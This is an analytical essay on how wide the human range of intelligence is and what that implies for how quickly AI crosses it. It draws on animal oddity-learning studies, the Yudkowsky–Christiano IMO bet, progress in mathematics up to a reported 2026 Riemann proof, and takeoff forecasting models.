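To compare people with animals, researchers need a task that both can learn. *A Developmental Analysis of the Comparative Difficulty Level of Oddity* (Payne, 1972) explains one such task, the oddity problem. The subject sees three objects, two of them identical, and gets a reward for choosing the odd one out. In a study from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn this, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The gap between the children and the best humans is 622 trials,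 about as large as the gap between the children and the chimpanzees (550) or the monkeys (710). The gap among humans is much larger as a ratio, since the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, while the children learned 1.7 times as fast as the chimpanzees.

I would not put much weight on these numbers. The comparison partly reflects age, and five-year-olds can't stand in for the least intelligent adults. The counts also vary greatly with the procedure. Payne cites a macaque that needed only about 400 trials in 1933, and an experiment in which over half of the kindergarten children succeeded within 54. In Noble and Thomas's *Oddity learning in the squirrel monkey*, all four monkeys learned a simple version within 61 trials, but the median on a harder one was 800. Thomas and Frost (1983) report that apes took 530 to 640 trials on another difficult version and monkeys took 940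 to 2,060, a much clearer gap than in the earlier figures.

Language also makes the comparison harder. In *Children's Performance on “Animal Tests” of Oddity*, Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996) gave young children the task without verbal instructions, as monkeys are tested, and many struggled. They learned it rapidly once the researchers told them what to do. A child who needs hundreds of trials may therefore be spending them working out what the experimenter wants.

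Training probably explains much of the human range on tasks like chess. A thousand years ago the median person could not write or do written arithmetic, and schooling changed that while the brain's design stayed the same. Most people can repeat only four or five digits backwards, but memory specialists have trained themselves to recall sequences of hundreds. László Polgár taught his three daughters chess from early childhood, and two became grandmasters and the third an international master. None of them reached Kasparov's level, so training may not explain the very top of the range. The sisters also had the same parents, so their success doesn't separate the effect of training from that of inherited ability.

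If training explains most of the range in human performance, Yudkowsky and Grace disagree less than they seem to. The same person can go from beginner to champion in twenty years. So Yudkowsky could be right that human brains are very similar in design, while Grace is also right that human performance on a given task varies widely.

### Can one line rank all minds?

These comparisons all assume that mice, chimps, people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. AI Impacts concedes that it has no good measure for comparing different organisms and relies on an intuitive spectrum. Alexander remarked that mice cannot play chess, so it is unclear what playing at the level of a mouse would mean.

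Ranking people by intelligence on a single line works fairly well because those who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. That pattern need not hold for other kinds of mind. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human and can do nothing else, and current language models also have uneven abilities.

Suppose a driverless car scores 9 for reflexes and 3 for handling odd situations, while a human driver scores 5 and 7. If the two skills count equally, they tie at 6. If reflexes make up 70% of the total, the car wins by 7.2 to 5.6, and if they make up 30%, the human wins by 6.4 to 4.8. Two people can therefore both be right about each driver's skills and still disagree about which driver is better.

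How a forecaster weights different abilities matters less if AI overtakes people at nearly everything within a few years, because almost any weighting then gives a similar date. So far the dates have been far apart. Machines passed people at arithmetic by the middle of the twentieth century and at chess around its end, but in November 2026 driverless cars were still entering closed construction zones. The crossing time for intelligence as a whole therefore depends heavily on which abilities a forecaster counts.

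## What the idea predicted about AI takeoff, and what has happened since

Alexander ended *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* with two forecasts, both based on the idea that humans are far above other animals and also far apart from one another. The good news was that steadily improving AI would take a long time to cross the human range in common sense, scientific planning and political acumen, as it had in chess. The bad news was that evolution had produced this huge range very quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make much bigger by adding more hydrogen.

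The forecasts differ because the first assumes steady progress, while the second gives a reason why progress might jump. Alexander admitted that the second didn't match the AI of 2017, when each improvement in chess engines or self-driving cars took a lot of work. He thought it might come true later, after AI reached some critical mass.

Both forecasts can be right if each step takes much more computing power than the last, as in chess, where steady gains in rating took exponentially more of it. Easy scaling would then produce a fast crossing of the human range only if the returns to computing power improved or the supply grew faster and faster.

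### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis in a month

Two years earlier, Alexander had described a much faster takeoff. OpenAI had just announced that it would share its research with everyone, and Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued that this would be dangerous in a hard takeoff. In his example, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on January 1, and by February 1 it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun. Nobody would have time to test such a system while it was still harmless.

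That post also included a zoological IQ scale, on which nematodes scored 1, cows 90, chimps 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. On the 2017 scale, chimps had only a fifth of an average person's score.

Even the 2015 scale does not by itself imply a one-month takeoff. If AI had always improved fast enough to gain the ten points from cow to human in a month, it would have gone from nothing to a cow in nine months, but AI research was already about sixty years old. The scenario therefore requires progress to speed up enormously at around the cow's level. Alexander thought it might, because he suspected that all the hard design work was below that level. After that, researchers might reach human intelligence by changing the line of code that sets the number of simulated neurons, and superintelligence by adding another zero to that number.

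### Yudkowsky's concession

Yudkowsky began to revise his view after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had expected. He thought he had made a predictable mistake. AI was always going to gain some abilities before others, but he had found it easier to imagine a machine with all of them.

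In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the idea of a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he added that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history (about five years), and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said he had won a bet on this.

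The 7% figure is a fair defence of the diagram, which showed the human range as a small part of a long line, because five years is a small part of 75. But the figure is a poor defence of the idea that AI would cross the range almost at once. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had defined a fast rise as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

Measuring in calendar years also makes the diagram look more accurate than it should, because effort on AI has grown so much. If effort doubled every year, the last five years would contain about 97% of the total. Crossing the human range could then take up only 7% of AI's history but require nearly all of the effort.

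### The bet

Yudkowsky did not name the bet, but it was almost certainly the one in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky. In November 2021 the two argued about whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

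Yudkowsky and Christiano bet "epistemic credit" instead of money. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so he would gain one bit (the base-two logarithm of two) if it happened. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

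The win is some evidence that Yudkowsky was better at anticipating surprises, though he too had thought gold unlikely. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He had also warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. The bet also covered only when AI would reach gold, so Yudkowsky would still have won if AI had taken forty years to get from school level to gold in 2025.

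### What the critics and defenders said

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the concession. He had long considered the diagram the most obvious example of Yudkowsky's circle being badly wrong about AI. Adam Scholl objected that the diagram was about how much room there is above Einstein, which no recent evidence had challenged. Shlegeris at first accepted this and took back his criticism, but Yudkowsky told him there was no need, because he had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

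Others defended the diagram by attributing the slow crossing to how language models are trained. Thane Ruthenis argued that these models rose quickly to roughly human level because they learn to imitate human writing, and then slowed down. Developers can easily copy text from the internet that shows how ordinary people think, but there is far less text to teach a model to think like the very best. On this view, the slow crossing is a result of the training data and is little evidence of how far apart dull and clever people are. An AI built differently could still cross the range quickly.

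Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher at Redwood, replied that the measurements showed no such slowdown. Performance had kept rising roughly with the logarithm of computing power, and on some measures it had risen faster after developers stopped relying mainly on imitation. Ruthenis answered that this described the whole field, but he meant a single training run, which takes a model from random noise to near-human ability in months. Each advance beyond that needs new research by people. Both positions can be true, just as AlphaZero trained in hours but followed decades of chess research. But progress since then is evidence against the idea that models get stuck near human level, at least in mathematics.

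A third defence was that the models seem cleverer than they are because their enormous knowledge may be making up for mediocre reasoning. In chess, for example, a person learns far more from a thousand games than a program does. If this defence is right, the models climbed slowly because they accumulated knowledge slowly, and the difference in reasoning between an idiot and a genius might still be small. The chess comparison is weak support, because developers have had little reason to make programs learn from few games when a program can easily generate more by playing against itself. One participant in the debate also estimated that game-playing networks are about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are ten to a hundred times smaller than human brains. Larger networks need fewer examples, so size could explain much of the difference in how many games people and programs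 need.

Scholl also questioned whether takeoff had begun. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has not grown nearly that fast. By this definition, AI's years within the human range are evidence about the period before takeoff. They don't show how fast progress will be once AI does most of the research.

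### Mathematics as a test case

The dates of AI's crossing in mathematics are now fairly clear. In October 2021 OpenAI reported that a system based on GPT-3 solved 55% of a set of primary-school word problems, on which a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Just before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no system had yet reached gold. That month an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

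In July 2026 AFP reported, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had achieved perfect scores. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to NDTV. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

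AI took five years and one month to get from the schoolchildren's problems to the Riemann hypothesis. That is about a tenth of the 49 years that chess programs needed, but more than 1,800 times as long as a day. Even the steps from silver to gold and from gold to a perfect score took a year each. In Alexander's hard takeoff, AI would get from the level of a cow to the same theorem in one month.

The start and end of the crossing are both disputable. If AI reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, as Yudkowsky suggested, the crossing took between two and two and a half years. Alpöge guided the approach to the proof until late in the work, when, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So the proof shows what a very good mathematician and an AI could do together. A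 stricter standard might require an AI that chooses its own problems and beats every mathematician without help, which would make the crossing longer. With any of these start and end points, the crossing takes longer than days but less than decades.

AI may cross the human range unusually quickly in mathematics because computers can check proofs, which gives developers endless reliable feedback for training. There is no such check for judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing.

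Sixty percent of 92 is about 55 pairs, nine more than random guessing would get on average. Scores from guessing typically vary by about five pairs, so the model's lead over chance is modest. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof, and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored below it. The test is small, and the experts' choices are opinions that could be wrong. Still, scientific planning was one of the areas where Alexander had expected AI to cross the human range slowly, and on this evidence it has barely begun to.

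### The human range as a unit of measurement

Forecasters still use differences between people to measure how far AI has to go. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

With some made-up numbers, the definition turns into a forecast:

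1. AI takes two years to go from the median professional to the best human.
2. Superintelligence is twice as far again, so at the same pace it takes another four years.
3. If AI then does the research and progress becomes five times as fast, the four years shrink to about ten months.

The second step assumes that a gap of a given size is as hard to cross above the level of the best human as below it, which nobody has been able to test. The third step depends almost entirely on how much progress speeds up. A forecaster who used the same human range but expected progress to become fifty times as fast would get an estimate of about a month.

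Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) instead measures the distance in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that going from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase took a year, this takeoff would last four years. If the first took a year and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, because AI was helping with the research, it would last about two years and nine months. Davidson's own median estimate was around three years.

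This avoids having to assign Einstein a score, because computing power has a natural unit. But somebody still has to guess how much computing power separates 20% from 100%, and it would be hard to rule out either a hundredfold gap or a millionfold one.

Such models also go out of date quickly. Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures model has only eight parameters and is listed in the *Notes* of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In February 2026, it predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. One important measure of progress changed course that same month.

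### When the rate changes

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra and Denain analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

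Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had found that some stretch of the human range corresponded to a fall of 0.11 in the loss. AI would take five years to cross it at the old rate, but eight and a half months at the new one. The human range would be just as wide, and the forecaster's measurement of the past would still be accurate.

But the new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The numbers are roughly consistent with this. At 0.022 a year, the loss fell by about 0.09 in the roughly four years before the break. If OpenAI made all of that progress in two good years, its normal pace was about 0.044 a year, and the two lost years left it another 0.09 to catch up on. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months,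 which is close to the missing 0.09 plus nine months of normal progress. Once OpenAI has caught up, the pace would drop back to 0.044 a year, and the forecaster's stretch would take two and a half years.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

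The February break does not appear in two broader capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide the change.

Progress on broader measures has also changed pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four metrics around the time reasoning models arrived. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but among more recent models it doubled about every three and a half. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of about a thousand hours takes ten doublings, or nearly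 six years at the first rate and just under three at the second.
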